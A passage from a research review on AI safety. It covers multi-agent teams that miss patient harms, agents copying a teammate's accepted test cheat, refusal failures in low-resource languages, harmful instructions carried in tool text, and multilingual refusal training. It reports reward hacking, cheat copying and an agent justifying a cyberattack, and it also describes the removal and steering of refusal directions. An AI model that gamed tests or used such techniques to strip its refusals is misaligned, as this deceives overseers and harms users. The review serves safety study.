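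Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of the sepsis experiment and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after accounting for these behaviours.

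| Behaviour taken into account | Single agent's remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, or (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1. The largest reduction comes at the last step, so failing to look for problems was only part of the cause. Agents in teams also noticed problems and left them alone, often because the fault lay outside their own part of the program. This is fairly reasonable behaviour for a model trained to follow instructions closely.

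This analysis has the same weakness as the evidence about belonging in the Learning Together trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign which agents tested the program. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's performance. It had to support each label with a quotation, but that information may still have influenced what it looked for.

The researchers' changes to the teams are stronger evidence. In one version, the manager had to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. Averaged over the models, these teams caught 26.4 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams did, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. In another version, every programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was told to fix any problem they saw. This did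 not reliably help. Both versions mention safety and give permission to act, so the difference seems to come from making one agent responsible, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document from the manager listing the safety requirements. The document alone helped less and hardly affected whether agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work.

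The sepsis experiment gives a full context-mechanism-outcome configuration: when a manager divides a job into narrow tasks (context), no agent takes charge of the whole (mechanism), and the program misses more patients (outcome). How widely this applies is less certain. In the news experiment, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were from Anthropic, and the safety lead alone gave uneven results with two of them.

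### Copying a teammate's cheating

Teams can also go wrong because agents see what their teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid prohibited the agents from cheating to pass the test and told them to report any problem they could not solve as specified. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

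Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid confirmed the effect by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

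The starting rate of 44% is much higher than 7%, and Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents in teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no other agent cheat. Part of the apparent team effect therefore comes from the instructions.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed how the record described it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so apparent permission matters. But most agents still copied the code, which suggests that having a working method matters too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172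 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on what was in the conversation, as we would expect, because the model's parameters had not changed.

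Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An example of cheating is evidently not enough by itself to make agents cheat, and the experiment does not show what was different about the second problem.

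Signs of the same behaviour have also appeared outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing.

Unlike some models, Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow its teammates in cheating. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one model from Anthropic. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

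## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers investigate which happened by examining the internal activity of models whose parameters are public.

### Directions and scores

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A single number rarely represents anything as general as harm, so researchers treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They look for a direction in that space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

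To find the line, they run many requests of both kinds through the model, average its activity for each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction, v. The harmfulness score of a new request x is the distance of its activity, h(x), along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. In an invented two-dimensional example, the harmful average is (5, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activity (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 5.8 than to the harmless average's score of 0.8.

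The direction reflects any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to harm. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful prompts from a model's activity. It was right every time at first, but it was detecting length, because the harmless prompts were shorter. With prompts of equal length, its accuracy fell to between 87% and 99%.

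A score may track harm without affecting whether the model refuses. To test for an effect, researchers also change the model's internal activity along the direction being scored, which raises the score without changing the request. If the model now refuses a request it previously answered, the direction affects refusal.

Some researchers call such a direction a refusal direction and others a harmfulness direction, although they compute it in almost the same way. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies this by showing that the directions differed across eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Moving a model's activity along any of them still had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

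### Refusal in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto) tested three small open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% and seven had between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, with less than 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

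| Requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful, Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful, average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless, average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

The true refusal rates in low-resource languages may be lower still. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they disagreed with it on 45. In 32 of those 45 cases, GPT-4o-mini had counted the answer as a refusal and the people had not.

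The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Even the worst results were far above the 50% expected by chance. Removing the direction made refusals rare in high-resource languages, and adding it restored many refusals in low-resource ones.

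However, harmful requests had lower scores on average in low-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of the direction there to get the most refusals. Invented numbers show how a lower score could cause the failure. Suppose that a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and that scores are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Language | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
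|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 to 3 | 6 to 9 | All |
| Swahili | −2 to 1 | 3 to 6 | One third |

The model answers two thirds of the harmful Swahili requests, although a threshold of 2 would perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In context-mechanism-outcome terms, when a request is in a language with little training text (context), the signal of harm is present but too weak to activate the disposition to refuse (mechanism), so the model complies (outcome). The rival explanation is that the model cannot detect harm in Swahili. If that were true, the ranges for harmful and harmless Swahili requests would overlap, and no threshold would separate them perfectly.

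Real models may have no sharp threshold for refusal. A weaker refusal signal also doesn't explain why false refusals rose from 1.1% to 9.8% in low-resource languages, since lower scores should make them less common. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, because Qwen refused 40% of harmless requests in that language. Without Yoruba, the low-resource average is still 6.5%, so something besides a weak signal must be affecting refusal.

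Aziz and colleagues built a remedy based on their explanation. A small classifier uses the model's activity to classify a request as harmful or harmless. If the request is classified as harmful, the software adds the harmfulness direction, and otherwise it removes the direction. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in the six low-resource languages.

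| Model | No intervention | Classifier set with high-resource languages only | Classifier also given 64 examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Llama departs from the pattern. Setting the classifier's threshold with examples from high-resource languages made Llama less selective than no intervention, and only examples in the target language improved it. Examples from one low-resource language also worked poorly for others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Llama classifier scored 0.80 in the language that supplied the examples and 0.63 in the others, while Gemma's scored 0.91 in both cases. The right threshold for Llama therefore depends on the particular language, not just on whether it is low-resource.

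### Weaker or unused representations

In an earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attributed more of the failure to how models represent requests. They compared 14 languages, including English, and found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. A direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai also affected refusal in the other languages. But harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct groups outside English, and the researchers argued that this weakens the signal to refuse.

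The silhouette score measures how distinct the two groups of requests are. For a single request, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to requests in the same group and b is the average distance to requests in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

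The same model's silhouette score averaged 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German. Yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 4% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to a compact but poorly separated group of harmful requests. That may be right, but it means the silhouette score is an unreliable guide to refusal.

It also measures something different from what Aziz and colleagues measured. Requests vary in topic and style as well as harm, so two groups can look poorly separated across thousands of dimensions even if they separate well along a single line. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful requests their models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones, where a lower harmfulness score would put them, so the two studies are consistent on this point.

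The study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili by Oppong and colleagues is harder to reconcile. They computed the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in each language and asked how much of the English difference it contained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The main results cover three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%.

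A model may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the retained share is low. In the two-dimensional example, the English difference was (4, 3). If the difference in another language is (−3, 4), harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as in English but along a different line, and the retained share is zero because 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0.

The findings still conflict. A retained share near zero implies that harmful and harmless requests get almost the same average score on the English direction. For Amharic in Llama the share was −7%, so the harmful requests scored slightly lower than the harmless ones. But Aziz and colleagues, who measured separation along the high-resource direction rather than one chosen for each language, found that harmful requests scored clearly higher in every language, including Amharic and Swahili, in models of the same families and similar size.

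The results may conflict because one team derived its direction from ten languages pooled together and the other from English alone. The two teams also used different requests and did not always read the same layer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) shows that the choice of layer can matter a great deal. In Qwen2.5 14B, the direction for Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia, was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova read first, but the two were more alike at much later layers. The Tajik and English directions were more alike at earlier layers. A researcher who reads only one layer may therefore conclude that a signal is missing when it is present at another layer.

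Ivanova also added the English direction to see how many refusals it would restore:

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

A signal already present in the model was enough to repair nearly all the refusal failures in Belarusian, which is close to Russian, but only about half of those in Bashkir and Tajik. The model also separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in those two languages. This suggests a gradient from languages the model handles fairly well, where a usable signal is present but doesn't trigger refusal, to languages it barely handles, where the signal itself is weaker.

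Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. They found that the model's direction for harm was almost the same in those languages as in English, with a similarity of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is identical. They conclude that the model's failures to refuse do not come from failing to detect harm.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues themselves think that models may encode harmful concepts without passing them on to whatever produces refusal. In one case they describe, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. They also call their evidence correlational, because they measured the models' activity without changing it. Aziz and colleagues claim only that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many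 of the failures, and they accept that some languages may need better representations.

### Harmful instructions that arrive through tools

Tools give harmful instructions another way to reach a model, since a third party may have written the text that comes with a tool. Syed and Yasaei gave ten open models the same harmful instructions, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in a tool's text. GPT-OSS 120B followed 47% of the instructions in the tool's text and 12% of those in the user's message. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern, following 25% in the tool's text and 62% in the user's message.

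This comparison mixes two changes, because only the models that received the tool's text could act on it. When the researchers provided the same tools in both conditions, eight of the ten models followed fewer instructions from the tool's text than from the user. The difference averaged 12 percentage points for models marketed for work as agents and 36 points for general-purpose models. It also depended on which part of the tool's text contained the instruction. Whether tools make models less safe therefore depends on the model and where the harmful text comes from.

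Syed and Yasaei expected a model to have a clearer internal signal of harm in whichever channel it resisted more. Llama 3.3 70B resisted instructions from tools more than instructions from the user, yet simple classifiers were 2 to 12 points less accurate at recognizing them. A classifier trained on one channel also worked poorly on the other, and in the deepest layer tested it did little better than guessing. They then copied the model's activity from a harmful prompt into a harmless one. In later layers, this moved the output towards the harmful prompt's usual output, and copying in the other direction had the reverse effect. GPT-OSS 120B gave similar results. They conclude that both models contain a signal that affects behaviour but is too complex for a simple classifier to read.

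The results support the narrower conclusion that the classifiers detected a signal within a single channel, where they were right at least 87% of the time, but did not find one common to both channels. Copying all the activity at a late layer also transfers nearly everything that determines the next word, not just information about harm. In the last layer of GPT-OSS, the copy was therefore bound to reproduce the harmful prompt's effect completely, and it did. Adding one direction changes much less, so it isolates a cause better. The evidence from Llama is also thin, because the harmful and harmless prompts led to different first words in only six of 50 cases.

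These experiments also do not explain why some models in the GAP tests refused in writing but still made the forbidden tool call, because in those tests the harmful request came from the user. To explain that, researchers would have to read and change the models' internal activity as the models choose a tool call.

### The first words of an answer

A model can detect harm and still fail to refuse if training has tied refusal to one point in its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. It measured how much alignment training had changed the next-token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The change was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

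The aligned Llama 2 began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with such a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. The base model had no alignment training, but it had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Alignment training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. If an answer begins in some other way, the training does much less to prevent a harmful continuation.

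Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write training examples rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening, so the training seldom corrects what the model would write after one.

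Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why training on written refusals affects the opening words most. The training signal on each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 gets a signal of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing from it. In their measurements, however, base models gave later words a probability of only around 0.5 on average, so the signal weakens after the opening but does not disappear as it does in the idealized case.

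Later work suggests that a model can still detect harm after it has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, at least when researchers read it at the markers that normally open the model's turn. As with low-resource languages, the information is present in the model but does not trigger a refusal.

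Researchers have also tried to spread the effect of training over more of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference tuning in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard tuning did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request and decides before it answers, which shifts the effect of training from a refusal's opening words to the assessment. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

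Shallow training might help explain failures in other contexts. A tool call has no opening sentence where the model can refuse, and a refusal in Igbo starts with different words from one in English. If training mainly made a few English phrases more likely, it might have little effect in either case. To test this, researchers could train one model to refuse in its opening words and another to refuse at any point, then compare them in new languages and with tools.

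### Several mechanisms behind one outcome

Models that fail in the same way on the surface can fail at different points inside. Aziz and colleagues sorted the harmful requests that their models still answered after the intervention with 64 examples:

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier detected the harm, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 50% |
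| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 68% |

A better classifier could fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a third of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but the model answered more than half of all the harmful requests despite the added direction. The researchers did not adjust the strength of the intervention for each language, so it may have been too weak for Amharic. The classifier is also separate from the model, so a harm it missed could still have been present elsewhere in the model's activity.

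The interventions show that the score affects refusal, but not why the score is lower in Amharic than in English. The obvious explanation is a shortage of Amharic in pretraining, but the only evidence for it so far is a correlation with the amount of text on the web.

The direction may partly reflect how the researchers chose their requests. The harmful ones came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two groups probably differ in style as well as harm. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful requests from two other datasets, and their best Gemma classifier was still right at least 90% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. But the harmless requests still came from the original collection or translations of it. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how to store pesticides safely, would be a stricter test.

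Most of the evidence about languages comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Larger models may represent more languages well, and their developers may have trained them to refuse in more languages. A weak signal in low-resource languages also cannot explain why 22 of Zhang and colleagues' model settings were more vulnerable in English than in those languages.

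## Training experiments on refusal and preferences

Studies of finished models can show where a failure occurs, but rarely which part of training caused it. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. The company suspected, with some evidence, that newer training environments were responsible. But successive models usually differ in other ways too, such as size and pretraining data.

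A training experiment rules out most of these alternatives. Researchers take copies of one model, train each copy differently and give them all the same test. In Dalkin and colleagues' terms, this varies the resource and holds the context fixed. Any difference in behaviour comes from the training or from chance, since training involves randomness. Researchers can also give different models the same training to see how much its effect depends on what each model had already learned.

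### Refusal training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani used the first design in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other people had removed the refusal direction, so the models answered most harmful requests. They used direct preference optimization to teach the models to refuse again. In every training pair, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was harmful. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 languages, and they tested the models on 1,400 other harmful requests per language.

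The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The study calls these low-resource, although they all have far more text online than Yoruba or Igbo.

| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, other six | 70B, high-resource | 70B, other six |
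|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Results from the 70B model support this conclusion. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. However, English training had a large effect in the six lower-resource languages, reducing the average rate of harmful answers from 68.7% to 9.1%.

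The paper's figures show that the mix of all 12 languages was the worst of the four for the 8B model, with 3.5% harmful answers over all languages compared with 2.5% after English-only training. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the mix worked best for both models.

The small model did well after English-only training partly because it could hardly carry out any request, harmful or not, in languages such as Slovak. It replied in Slovak to only 23% of the Slovak requests. On harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, its answers in the six lower-resource languages scored 1.1 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for the original Llama. The 70B model nearly always replied in the right language and scored 3.5, so its results are better evidence about refusal.

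The 12-language mix also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so the 70B model may have improved because of the extra training rather than the extra languages. Separating the two effects would have required an English set of 34,668 pairs or a mixed set of 2,889.

The starting models also limit the conclusions. Meta had already trained the original Llama models to refuse, and removing one direction may have left other traces of that training. The experiment may therefore show how easily a model relearns refusal in several languages, and relearning could be easier than learning it for the first time.

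### Transfer from one language to another

A second experiment avoids the problem of size. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained each copy of the 8B model on one language and tested it in all 12. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, training in English worked better than training in the test language. In Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of requests after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Both copies answered in Latvian only about half the time, so differences in language switching do not explain this result.

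Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. After Latvian training, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. This may be because the model represents harm most clearly in English, so English examples teach it something more general, while Latvian examples mostly teach it how to respond to Latvian text. The researchers did not look at the models' internal activity after training, so the experiment does not test this explanation.

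They also report that refusal transfers better between related languages, but relatedness is at best a rough guide. Spanish training left 1.9% harmful answers in Portuguese and 18% in Lithuanian, and Portuguese training left 2.1% in Spanish and 21% in Lithuanian. But French training left 13.4% in Italian and only 1.9% in Slovak, although Italian is the closer relative. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, yet training in one did little to reduce harmful answers in the other.

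Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, got less encouraging results with English and Italian. They tested small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, most of which behaved worse in Italian. They compared fine-tuning (here, further training on example answers) in English alone with fine-tuning in both languages. English fine-tuning sometimes failed to improve behaviour in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual fine-tuning was also unreliable and repeatedly did worse than other remedies, while changing the prompt generally worked.

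In RefusEU, by contrast, English-only training cut harmful answers in Italian from 64% to 3% in the 8B model. The two studies differ in their models, tests and training methods. The difference in training methods may matter because preference tuning shows a model both a good answer and a bad one, whereas fine-tuning on examples usually shows only the good one. Together, the studies show that adding a language to the training data does not always make a model safer in that language.

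### Why training against toxic text carried over

An earlier experiment on toxicity found much broader transfer. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 English pairs, each made up of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models the beginnings of toxic texts in 17 languages and had them write 25 short continuations of each. The small multilingual model mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the texts before training and 3.9% afterwards.

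Larger models improved less. Llama 3 8B fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, and Aya-23 8B from 56.8% to 23.2%. Li and colleagues think this is probably because they adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in these models but all of mGPT's. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent.

They looked for the mechanism in mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the model's activity, and when it does, it adds a fixed list of numbers to that activity, which makes some words more likely. For one layer, the sum of these contributions is

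output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds and vⱼ is the list it adds. Using English text, the researchers searched for neurons whose lists promoted toxic words and which were active when the model continued toxic texts. They found 36 among the model's 196,608 neurons.

These neurons were multilingual. Many of them promoted words with similar meanings in several languages, and toxic texts in many languages activated them. When the researchers turned all 36 down without training, average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Preference tuning in English also made the neurons less active in every language. In this configuration, a model whose languages share neurons for toxic words (context) learns from English examples to activate those neurons less (mechanism) and writes less toxic text in all of those languages (outcome).

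The explanation also predicts that training in English should help less in languages that the model represents differently. To measure how similar the representations were, the researchers checked how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only mGPT's internal activity. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matching, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English did best, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech did worst. Those four also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation cannot separate the effect of similarity to English from the effect of the amount of text.

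Refusal may transfer less well because it requires more of the model. A model can write less toxic text just by avoiding certain words, but to refuse a request for help with insurance fraud, it has to recognize a harmful purpose in text that may contain no offensive words, and then give a different kind of answer. Harm may also be harder to recognize in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, and Oppong and colleagues found only weak links to the English representation.

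The choice of languages also accounts for some of the contrast. The program that scored toxicity worked only in languages with a medium or large amount of text, so the experiment didn't cover languages like Igbo and Javanese, where most of the well-known failures of refusal occur. In the European languages of RefusEU, refusal training in English also carried over fairly well. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their 8B models on the same collection of toxic texts that Li's group used, the English-only version did best of the four, with 1.0% harmful answers.

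If shared representations explain transfer, training that targets them should improve refusal. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested this by first identifying the pathways inside a model that support refusal in both high-resource and other languages. Models were already safer in languages that shared more of these pathways, and disabling them reduced safety more in those languages. The researchers then trained the models on matching requests in different languages, concentrating the changes on the shared pathways. In both models they tested, this produced fewer harmful answers on average than the other training methods they compared.

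### Reward models that cannot tell good answers from bad

Krasnodębska and Li's teams knew in advance which answer in each pair was better. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually rely on a reward model to judge new answers, and it may not work in every language. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with a review of 207 studies, reports that multilingual reward models choose the better of two answers 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, they do so 49% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

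A simplified calculation shows why this would spoil the training. Suppose each comparison pushes the model equally hard towards the answer that the reward model scores higher. If the reward model is right with probability q, the average push towards better answers is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. With q at 65%, 1,000 comparisons include 650 pushes in the right direction and 350 in the wrong one, for a net gain of 300. With q at 50%, the pushes cancel out.

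Lucas and colleagues say that reinforcement learning then has no gradient, meaning no direction in which to improve. Strictly speaking, it still has one, because the reward model still scores some answers higher than others. Training will move the model towards whatever the scores reflect, such as longer answers or familiar phrases. Collecting more answers in the same language would not help, since the same reward model would score those wrongly too.

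They also cite evidence that the language gap appears during alignment training. Before that training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 77.4% of the time in high-resource languages and 80.4% of the time in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap grew from 3 points to 21. This fits the training mapping, with pretraining as the context. However, most of these figures come from the 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, and Lucas's group calls for others to replicate them.

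The position paper goes further and argues that no alignment training after pretraining can make up for missing data. The evidence on reward models does not establish this. A reward model that fails in Hausa spoils training that uses its scores for Hausa answers, but developers can also train in English and rely on transfer, or train on pairs of answers in which they already know the refusal is better. In RefusEU, preference tuning on such pairs brought the 70B model below 1% on average in the six lower-resource languages. It is unknown whether this would work as well in Hausa.

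Lucas and colleagues tested 20 classifiers that detect harmful text on Standard American English and 50 other dialects of English. Without further training, the classifiers were right 82.8% of the time on the standard dialect and 67.1% on the others. Fine-tuning on the dialects cut the gap to at most 0.2 points, although the classifiers still missed harmful text 5.6 to 6.4 points more often for six groups of speakers. The researchers take these remaining errors as support for their view that alignment cannot fully repair gaps in pretraining. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the overall gap, which suggests later training can repair a great deal when the model already knows the language reasonably well.

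### Safety training for agents

Transfer to agents is a different problem because a careful agent needs to do more than refuse. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools, and most of the tasks were legitimate but risky. In one, a user says that a patient needs a larger dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Refusing would not help the patient, and guessing the dose could be dangerous.

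Plaut started with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that their developers had already safety-trained. One evaluator model scored their safety between 1.4 and 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. The models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. Given the request about the drug, Qwen 2.5 7B picked a new dose itself and entered it in the patient's record. Training on harmful requests in chat would hardly have taught it not to do this, so the failure is better described as a gap in what the training covered than as a refusal that failed to carry over.

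Plaut then trained the models on pairs of complete attempts at a task, preferring the safer one. After this training, the same Qwen model asked the user for the dose. To find out whether the improvement would last, Plaut trained the models again, this time to prefer more helpful attempts, and calculated the share of the safety gain that remained:

persistence = (A − C) / (B − C)

A is the safety score after training for safety and then helpfulness, B is the score after safety training alone, and C is the score after helpfulness training alone. In an invented example, if A is 2.46, B is 2.7 and C is 1.2, persistence is 1.26 / 1.5, or 84%.

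The actual average was also 84%, with results for individual models and settings between 64% and 105%. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training. Earlier studies of chat had found that further training, even on harmless data, can erode refusals. The results may differ because of what the models learned, since asking for missing information can also make an agent more helpful, whereas refusing a request cannot. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in this way, but has no evidence about the mechanism and has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

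Across all the training methods, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both at once gave a result on the same line. Yet an agent can get full marks on both scales by looking up the missing information before acting, and the training data contained attempts that scored well on both.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tried to train agents to consider the risks of an action before taking it. Under their method, MOSAIC, an agent writes a plan before it acts and can choose to add a separate safety check. The check covers risks such as whether an action is irreversible or exposes private data. The agent can then call a tool, ask the user a question or use a refusal tool that ends the task.

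During training, the agent attempts each task four times, and another model compares the attempts in pairs. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. The researchers chose comparisons because scoring each attempt separately may not distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that opens a private file and then stops. Qwen2.5 7B refused 87% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm after training with comparisons and 79% after training with separate scores.

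The same training changed three models in different ways. The table shows refusal rates on AgentHarm, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Malicious tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after | Steps with a safety check, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 87% | 13%, 15% | 72% |
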